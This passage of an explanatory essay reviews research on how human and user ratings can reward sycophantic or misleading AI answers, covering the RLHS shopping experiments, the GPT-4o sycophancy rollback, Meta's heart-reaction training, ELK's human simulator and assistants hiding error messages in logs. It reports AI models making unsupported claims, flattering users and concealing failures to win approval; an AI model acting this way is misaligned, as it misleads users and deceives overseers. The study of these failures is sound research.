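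The programming result is somewhat more reliable because the problems with it were less severe. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not test how much of the 18.3-point increase this explains. But the increase came from a reward for passing two easy tests, not from preference labels, so it is evidence about incomplete checks, which developers can use with or without human raters.

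The evidence best supports the conclusion that training can make a model's mistakes more convincing when the reward cannot distinguish true claims from merely plausible ones. The increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points are not estimates of what happens in commercial training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how much this incentive affects standard training on annotators' labels, which they distinguish from training on users' feedback.

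### What is missing from the evidence

Very little of this evidence comes from labels used to train a model. The reward model in the misconceptions test learned partly from human preference labels, and one of the reward models for the story questions was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The crowdworkers in the misconceptions test and the quality raters in the assertiveness study did much the same work as paid annotators, but their judgments were not used to train a model. The studies of health advice, lie detection, circuits and conspiracy theories covered other tasks, so their relevance to preference training is an inference.

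The evidence is most limited for the first error. Even the misconceptions test did not record which answers surprised which people. No published study seems to have both measured how often raters reject a correct answer because they did not expect it and tested how this affects a trained assistant.

Such an experiment would use questions that have verified answers but on which people disagree. Raters would first give their own answer and say how sure they are. Later, they would compare a correct answer with a wrong one, matched for length, tone and quality of explanation. The same correct answer would surprise some raters and not others, so differences between the answers could not explain why the two groups chose differently. If 90 percent of the raters who expected the correct answer chose it, and 60 percent of the raters who didn't expect it chose it, the penalty for surprise would be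 30 percentage points.

Raters who start out wrong may also be worse at judging arguments, which would inflate that figure. To separate the effect of expectation from that of poor judgment, the researchers could choose obscure questions and tell a random half of the raters beforehand that most people favor a particular answer, without revealing that it is wrong. They would have to correct the misinformation afterward. Varying the time limit and access to sources would then show whether raters reject surprising answers after checking them or only when they cannot check. The raters' stated confidence would help show how much of the penalty was reasonable doubt.

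Finally, the researchers would train two copies of one assistant on the same pairs, one with labels from surprised raters and the other with labels from unsurprised raters. They would then ask both copies new questions whose correct answers most people do not expect. If the copy trained on surprised raters' labels got fewer right, training on those labels would have made it favor expected answers over correct ones.

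## Ratings given before the outcome is known

Users who rate advice have to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice itself can change their guess. In the café case, a user who believes the congratulations expects to succeed and rates the answer highly, months before the accounts show whether that expectation was sound.

### How an answer raises its own rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this problem into symbols. They start from the user's utility, which adds up everything good and bad that follows from what the user does after the conversation:

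U = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are how much the user values what happens at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count less. The total depends on the true state of the world, s (such as whether the café can make money), and on the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, z, which includes their beliefs and plans. EU(s, z) is the average utility that follows from a given s and z.

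The foresight value is the utility that the user expects:

V_foresight = average of EU(s, z) when s is drawn from b(s | z)

where b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to each state of the world. The hindsight value replaces these beliefs with those of a separate model:

V_hindsight = average of EU(s, z) when s is drawn from P(s)

where P(s) comes from a model of the world that does not take the conversation as input.

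In the foresight value, the state of mind z affects both what the user will do and what the user believes about the world. Advice is supposed to change what people do, but if it also makes the user more optimistic, its rating goes up even when nothing else improves. The hindsight value includes only the effect on the user's actions.

Suppose the café will either earn the user $40,000 or lose the user's $40,000, and the real chance of success is 25 percent.

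| | Congratulation | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, as the user now sees it | 80% | 40% |
| What the user does | Invests | Keeps the money |
| Foresight value | +$24,000 | $0 |
| Hindsight value | −$20,000 | $0 |

A rater who cares only about the money picks the congratulation if rating before the outcome is known, but the warning if rating afterward. Liang and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

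Ratings given in real hindsight partly reflect luck. A quarter of the users who went ahead after being congratulated would make $40,000 and might well praise the advice. Real hindsight also takes time. Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, hindsight ratings approach an ideal rating as the rater sees more of what follows, but they can do so slowly. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per month, everything after the first year still carries 28 percent of the total weight.

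### The shopping experiment

Developers can't wait a year for each label, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before asking for a rating. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

Their main test takes place in an imaginary online store. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three items. The store's chatbot has a table that lists each item's price and marks each of eight features as present, absent or unspecified. The customer can't see the table and has to ask the chatbot, although some versions of the test show the customer the prices.

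Buying nothing gives the customer a utility of 0, and buying an item that lacks the required feature gives −1. If the item has the feature, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the more expensive one gives 0.77.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, and then chose which of two stores had given more satisfactory service. In one version of the experiment, it made this choice right after the conversation. In the other, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether the item it had bought met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 of these preference labels and used them to train smaller models to act as the chatbot.

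The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a common algorithm for RLHF.

| Training method | When the rater chose | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while utility fell. No purchase has a utility below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought an item without the feature they needed, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

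The chatbots got these results by making claims about product features that the table did not support. In one example, a customer needed a television that could play 3D movies, and the table did not specify whether the cheapest one, at $953, could. A Llama 3 8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it could. The version trained with hindsight said that the table did not specify this and pointed to a suitable television at $1,475.

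Hindsight ratings made utility positive, but 0.18 is only a little better than buying nothing. The simulated customers were also less satisfied. On the original five-point scale, their satisfaction under PPO was about 4.9 with immediate ratings and 3.8 with hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. They also tested the shopping chatbots' general honesty. On one test of whether a model can recognize made-up answers to questions, Llama 3 8B scored 0.57 before the shopping training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training with hindsight. A measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, also got slightly worse with immediate ratings, going from 0.685 to 0.700, and slightly better with hindsight, at 0.667.

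### The same store with human customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one shopping task. Half used a Llama 3 8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers that the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

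| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The large differences in the last three rows are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the first row, people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, and the gap of 0.05 is well within sampling error. They neither preferred the misleading chatbot nor noticed that it was misleading. Among the misleading chatbot's users, the first rating did not correlate significantly with utility.

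This result is weaker than the simulation's, where satisfaction climbed almost to the maximum as utility fell. The human study did not include the chatbot as it was before training, so it can't show whether training on immediate ratings made people more satisfied. The participants also had little at stake, since each received $1.10 for about five minutes and the researchers had assigned the requirement. Someone who had actually spent $953 on the wrong television would probably have been angrier, but might also have checked the listing first.

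### Simulated raters and simulated outcomes

To check the simulated rater, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten pairs of store conversations to 30 people. The model's preference matched the majority's for all ten pairs, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent, and the majority's preference doesn't show how divided the 30 people were. The participants also seem to have chosen a store without learning how their purchases turned out, so the check supports the simulated foresight ratings more than the hindsight ones.

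Outcomes are harder to simulate accurately outside the store, where the simulation can't just look them up in a table. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate a less accurate simulation, because the simulation works out the outcome without reading the chatbot's claims, so a false claim cannot improve it. In support, they report that utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when they replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model.

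A simulator's mistakes can still train an assistant to give bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicts that most cafés will thrive, the user who invests will appear to do well, and the hindsight rating will favor the congratulatory reply. Hindsight simulation can stop an assistant from earning higher ratings by inflating the rater's forecast, but the ratings may still be wrong if the simulator lacks relevant facts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages and long-term consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

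Even a correct outcome can mislead a rater who sees only part of it. The researchers report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Their chatbot, trained with partial hindsight, recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model and would then have learned that it met the requirement, but not that the other model would have saved $180. The researchers also tried showing the rater all the hidden information, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but real users rarely see what they did not choose.

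### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Real conversations do not come with a utility score, so researchers have to look for other signs that an answer served the user badly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in conversations with Claude. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.) They were interested in three ways that a conversation might leave a person worse off:

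- It could distort the user's beliefs, for instance if Claude confirms that colleagues are conspiring against the user.
- It could distort the user's value judgments, for instance if Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict.
- It could distort the user's actions, for instance if Claude writes a message to an ex-partner and the user sends it unchanged.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

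The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. When the transcript contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who seemed to have acted against their own values, or to have accepted a judgment that was not really theirs, gave far fewer.

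This looks like the pattern in the shopping experiment, where people are content until they learn the outcome. But the ratings had to differ somewhat whenever they were given, because of the remarks the researchers used to identify each group. They recognized regretted actions by remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", which is already a bad review of Claude, and adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a good one.

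The higher approval for potential distortion is less circular, but it does not establish that users prefer distorting answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People also choose when to leave a rating, and those who do may differ from other users. The classifier was fairly rough. It came within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but that measure would count a moderate rating of a mild case as a success. It seems unlikely that the higher approval arose only because people rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones, since Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across subjects.

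They also tested whether a reward model would favor such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-N sampling with a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often the top-scoring answer had potential for distortion. The reward model did not reproduce the preference that the thumbs-up data seemed to show, but it did not counteract it either.

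This null result is hard to interpret. The grader that labeled the answers was noisy, sometimes classifying two answers differently for no apparent reason, and noise makes any real preference look smaller. The grader also counted direct answers to questions about values as distortions, and counted redirecting users to their own values as avoiding distortion. Some users may need a direct answer, so a good reward model would not always penalize it.

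### Training on users' reactions

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known example of a model trained on such ratings. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

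User approval influenced both the update's training, through thumbs data, and the decision to release it. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. It sided with the users and released the update. The A/B test measured much the same approval as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval without helping.

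The episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data, because OpenAI published no comparison in which only that data varied. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of the user and added fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that each change may have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Afterward the company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would help with outcomes that users eventually notice.

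Meta ran a better-controlled experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart, which the app calls a Love reaction. Users give one to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Users received one of the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

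| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rise of 28 percent means about 128 hearts per 100,000 prompts instead of 100. The smaller rise is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1 to 19 percent. Even that margin is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one person can send many. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained for hearts.

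The answers mainly became more cheerful in tone, and their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The two versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of an answer, and the one with the higher weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was still talking.

The goodbyes show that a reward model can score a message highly because of a reaction that the message did not cause. Users often left a heart as they closed a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. The reward model therefore scored goodbyes highly, although they had not made the conversations pleasant. A chatbot trained with such a reward model might wish the café user good luck when it should ask about the rent.

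Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are associated with retention, which means a new user is still active in the second week. Users whose share of first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of staying, after adjusting for how much they used the chatbot that day. This is a correlation across users, and the A/B test counted hearts instead of retention. Retention would be measured later than hearts, but people also return to things that do them no good.

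The fall in helpfulness also needs careful interpretation, because the helpfulness score came from a reward model fitted to annotators' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that users' approval diverged from annotators' approval, but it did not measure whether users were better off.

### Approval after the work is done

Measuring benefit requires a result that does not depend on anyone's impression. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how long programmers took to finish their work. The researchers, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

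Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent.

The developers made these estimates after finishing the work and reporting how long each task took, yet they still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Knowing an outcome is not enough to judge what caused it. A developer learns how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it, just as the dishwasher customer never learned about the cheaper model. The café user who follows the warning has the same difficulty. If another investor rescues the café, or it never opens, the user learns little about what would have happened had they put in the $40,000.

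The slowdown is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Another 47 took 4 percent less, with a margin from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, since the developers who expected most from AI often refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The broader evidence is mostly favorable too. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a Microsoft study from July, cites several controlled studies in which AI made programmers faster and a few that found no significant difference or a lot of time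 spent on checking.

People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work remain much larger than the measured speedups. In May, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers and academics, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One possible reason is that people use AI for quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped as unimportant. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier gap between estimates and measurements, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The survey did not measure working times, and METR knows of only one study that collected both estimates and measured times from the same people, the 2025 experiment.

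Programmers also care about more than time. If AI makes the work less tiring, a developer could sensibly prefer to use it even if it saves no time or slows them slightly. And the developers were judging a tool over many tasks, which is different from choosing between two answers.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two kinds of chatbot answer in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students practicing mathematics in Turkey. One group had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, which would solve a problem if asked. Another had a version designed with input from teachers, which gave hints but withheld the solution. A third had only their usual materials. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the group that had used only the usual materials. Students who had used the version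 with hints largely avoided this loss.

PsyPost reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize it had harmed their learning. A student who rates a complete solution during practice has not yet taken the exam, so the rating would reflect relief at finishing the problem, not the lower exam score. However, the experiment did not collect such ratings. It also used a 2023 model, and students copied some of its wrong answers. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but students could still let it do the work for them, which the researchers identified as the other cause of the harm.

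The closest evidence on personal advice is a randomized trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), cited in *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). People readily followed an AI's advice about their lives, but doing so brought no lasting improvement in their well-being. This result is not evidence of harm, and it does not show whether blunter advice would have worked better.

Anderson and colleagues explain why developers seldom train on results like these. A change in someone's well-being or savings appears weeks or years after the conversation, and the company may never learn of it. Many other things will have affected the person by then, so it is difficult to tell which answer caused the change, even with good records. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and is tied to a particular conversation, so it is far easier to use as a reward.

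## Can preference labels alone distinguish expectation from benefit?

Because long-term results are hard to use as a reward, developers rely heavily on labels that raters give before anyone knows the outcome. Even a large set of these labels, analyzed carefully, may not reveal which answers benefit users, because the expected answer is usually also the better one. A reward for meeting expectations and a reward for benefiting the user therefore predict almost the same rater choices.

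### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one answer the rater expected and one they didn't. In 90 pairs, the expected answer is also better for the user, and raters always choose it. In the other 10, which include the café pair, the unexpected answer is better, but raters choose the expected one in six.

| | Pairs | Labels the expectation reward predicts | Labels the benefit reward predicts |
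|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer is better | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Unexpected answer is better | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 94 |

When each reward uses its best-fitting score gap, the average loss per label is 0.17 for the expectation reward and 0.23 for the benefit reward. Training therefore favors the expectation reward, which gives the worse answer the higher score in all ten pairs that the two rewards rank differently.

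More labels of the same kind don't help distinguish expectation from benefit. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the expectation reward matches 9,600 labels and the benefit reward matches 9,400, so the evidence for the expectation reward is stronger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agreement. Even though its analysis leaves out sampling noise and the limits of the reward model, the learned reward still favors agreement if raters do. The paper contrasts this with a test suite or proof checker, where a biased reward means somebody specified the check badly. A reward model that favors agreement may have learned its raters' preferences accurately.

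A real reward model can also learn a mixture. Suppose it adds *a* to the score of the expected answer and *b* to the score of the better one. The 90 pairs show only that *a* + *b* is large. The other ten depend on *a* − *b*, whose best-fitting value is log(6/4), or about 0.41, so expectation gets slightly more weight than benefit. At the exact optimum with β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the expected answer over the better one by about 58 in those ten pairs.

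If raters had followed expectation in four of the ten pairs instead of six, the benefit reward would have fit the labels better by the same margin. The result depends entirely on those ten pairs, and the developer can't identify them because the labels don't record why a rater chose an answer.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes a similar case, in which a reward is a weighted sum of two correlated qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions. If the differences between answers in the two qualities are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the answer that is better in one quality is worse in the other in 10 percent of pairs, as in the example. In this analysis, the best-fitting reward recovers the weights behind the raters' choices. If raters give expectation too much weight, the reward will too, even if it is estimated perfectly.

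Comparing raters reveals only the bias they don't share. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into the average bias of all raters and that rater's departure from it. Suppose one rater adds 0.2 to the score of every expected answer and another adds 0.6. The average of 0.4 depends only on the prompt and the answer, so training can absorb it into the reward. The assistant never sees who is rating, so it cannot represent the departures of 0.2 in each direction, which appear as disagreement between the raters. If both raters had added 0.4, they would have agreed, and their labels would not have revealed the bias.

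*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the same difficulty in records of users' behavior. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with a different scale. The paper addresses this by intervening in what users encounter instead of only observing what they do.

### Models that imitate the rater

The expectation reward still predicts four of the 100 labels incorrectly. A reward model that learned exactly when raters follow their expectations would predict all 100 correctly, but it would be no better for the user.

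*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the term "human simulator" for a model that answers as a person would. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, including one in which somebody tampers with the camera. The developers want it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

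Training could produce either of two models. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. If people label every training case correctly, the two models give identical answers and have the same loss. If people make even one mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. When a theft is too subtle for anyone to notice on camera, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

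Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better labels and found a counterexample to each:

- The person who operates the vault could label the cases, since they know what trick they tried. But a model that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of, would fit these labels too.
- AI assistants could teach the labelers more about how the vault works. But the AI that guards the vault may learn facts faster than people can, even with help.
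- The labelers could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

A later proposal, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, would reward a model for answers that are hard to predict or that change with the AI's internal state. A dishonest model could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a random number to choose among the stories that fit the video.

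These counterexamples come from a worst-case method, in which one plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a training strategy. They show that good labels don't guarantee an honest model, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into theorems. It defines an honest answer as one that states the possibility to which the model assigns the highest probability. Under one theorem, every fully capable model ends up imitating the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict. The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Training may then produce either an honest model or an imitator, and feedback on the answers alone cannot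 guarantee the honest one.

"Fully capable" is a strong assumption, since it means that the model earns the highest possible reward under every change in its environment. The theorems also assume that people and the model share the same concepts, and they cover only questions about the value of some variable. The second theorem applies only to training methods that do not distinguish between models that perform equally well. A method that also used information about the model's internals could select the honest model, if researchers could recognize it.

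*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the quality of oversight as another source of information. The developer varies that quality during training, tells the model how good the oversight is each time, and then asks the finished model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The paper cites experiments in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when its text was misleading, so the knowledge this method needs may already be in the model. But a model trained this way could still learn to imitate the best evaluator used in training rather than an ideal one.

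### What the rater saw and believed

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of an assistant's work. In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, either its installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried to install it.

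Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −5 and no attempt at 0. If the rater thinks that 10 percent of silent logs hide a failure, a silent log is worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5. The rater prefers this to a visible error, so training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they believed that more than 80 percent of silent logs hide a failure.

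Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such ratings produces a suboptimal policy, and the optimal policy looks worse to the rater, the trained policy has at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it makes the rater overestimate its work. In "overjustification", it gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, for instance by filling the log with details the rater doesn't want to read. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value they expect in place of the true value. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The result extends to DPO.

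Knowing what raters conclude from each log can solve the problem, but not always. Suppose the developer knows that the rater sees a 10 percent chance that the silent log, rated −0.5, hides a failure. The rating fits a value of −5 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt. It also fits +4 for a hidden failure and −1 for no attempt, which would make hiding errors a good thing. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of differences in values that the ratings cannot rule out. When there is no ambiguity, the ratings determine the rater's values up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

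The researchers tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the software task. Ordinary training never found the best action. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it three times, but the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

Nobody can list what a real rater believes about every possible course of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether an answer is correct. It cites an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball on video. A developer who knew about this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping, which is what the evaluators wanted.

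Lang and Forré's condition for recovering a rater's values is that the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that actually occur. If raters believe that every confident answer is correct, their ratings reveal only the combined value of confidence and correctness. The developer could separate the two if raters also rated some answers that they believed were confident but wrong. The developer also needs a model of the raters' beliefs, which can be inexact as long as it is flexible enough to represent whatever values and ratings the true beliefs allow. Lang and Forré suggest building this model from a language model's internal features, but they have not tested this. They also assume that raters can state a numerical value, and that it is a weighted sum of the features.

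*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that raters judge part of a course of events by what has happened so far plus their own estimate of what will follow. If they do, a developer can infer their goals without knowing their beliefs.

Raters may also hold beliefs about the AI itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better if the car drives excellently and worse if it drives poorly. A rater who overestimates the car's driving ability may choose the short road, and training then teaches a car that drives poorly to take it.

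They prove that if the labeler's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained policy's total reward falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ at 2 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The proof assumes that the labels have no noise and that the policy obeys all of them. The ideal estimate is the one that would lead to the best policy after training, so nobody can know it exactly beforehand.

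One experiment in a simulated grid with cliffs varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the labeler thought it did. At three of the four levels of randomness, the agent did best when the labeler's belief was correct. At the remaining level, 10 percent, it did better when the labeler assumed no randomness.

They then showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving safely, a second group a video of one driving badly, and a third group no video. They asked everyone to choose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. People who had seen the bad driving chose caution more often than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The experiment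 supports telling labelers what an AI can and can't do, but we don't know how much such beliefs affect the choice between two written answers.

At best, all of these methods recover what the rater wants. If a rater chose the congratulation because they expected the café to succeed, a developer who knows about that belief can conclude that the rater values success. Hindsight ratings aim to correct for the same belief by replacing it with an outcome. Neither approach helps if the rater wants something that is bad for the user.

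### Labels without a settled preference

Some labels may not reflect any stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when researchers repeated a question about politics months later. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

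In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They selected the cases for inconsistency, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are. The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of where a person could plausibly have a preference.

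In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. When researchers removed the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. The raters scored single prompts, so the 18.6 percent is not the share of preference labels that would change.

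The 18.6 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from consistent raters and for 11 when they drew only from inconsistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11 percent, and the two counts together are nearly 19 percent. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the raters is removed, which would also change some close ones.

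Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones may count as inconsistent, while one who gives every privacy prompt the same score counts as consistent. When one person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of comparisons, which is better evidence of inconsistency.

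A defender of current practice can reply that unstable choices still carry information. Someone who picks answer A in 75 percent of settings has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for. Random answers also cancel out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that weak preferences can be worth training on but object that the inconsistency in their data was skewed toward lower harm ratings, so it would not cancel out. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

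In the example with 100 pairs, non-attitudes can tip the labels toward the expected answer when raters without an opinion choose what sounds familiar. If all raters had no opinion on the ten difficult pairs and chose at random, the expected answer would win about five times, and the labels would favor neither reward. But suppose four raters recognize the better answer, and the other six have no opinion and pick whichever answer sounds familiar. The expected answer then wins six votes to four, although nobody had a real preference for it. Repeating the questions might not expose this, because a rater who always falls back on familiarity will be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency alone does not make a label valid.

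### Which expectations to keep

A developer who penalized expected answers would favor the worse answer in 90 of the 100 pairs. Some expected features, such as readability and following instructions, are worth keeping. One way to test a feature is to ask whether the user would still want it if they knew the relevant facts. The café user would still want the numbered steps, but not the promise of success.

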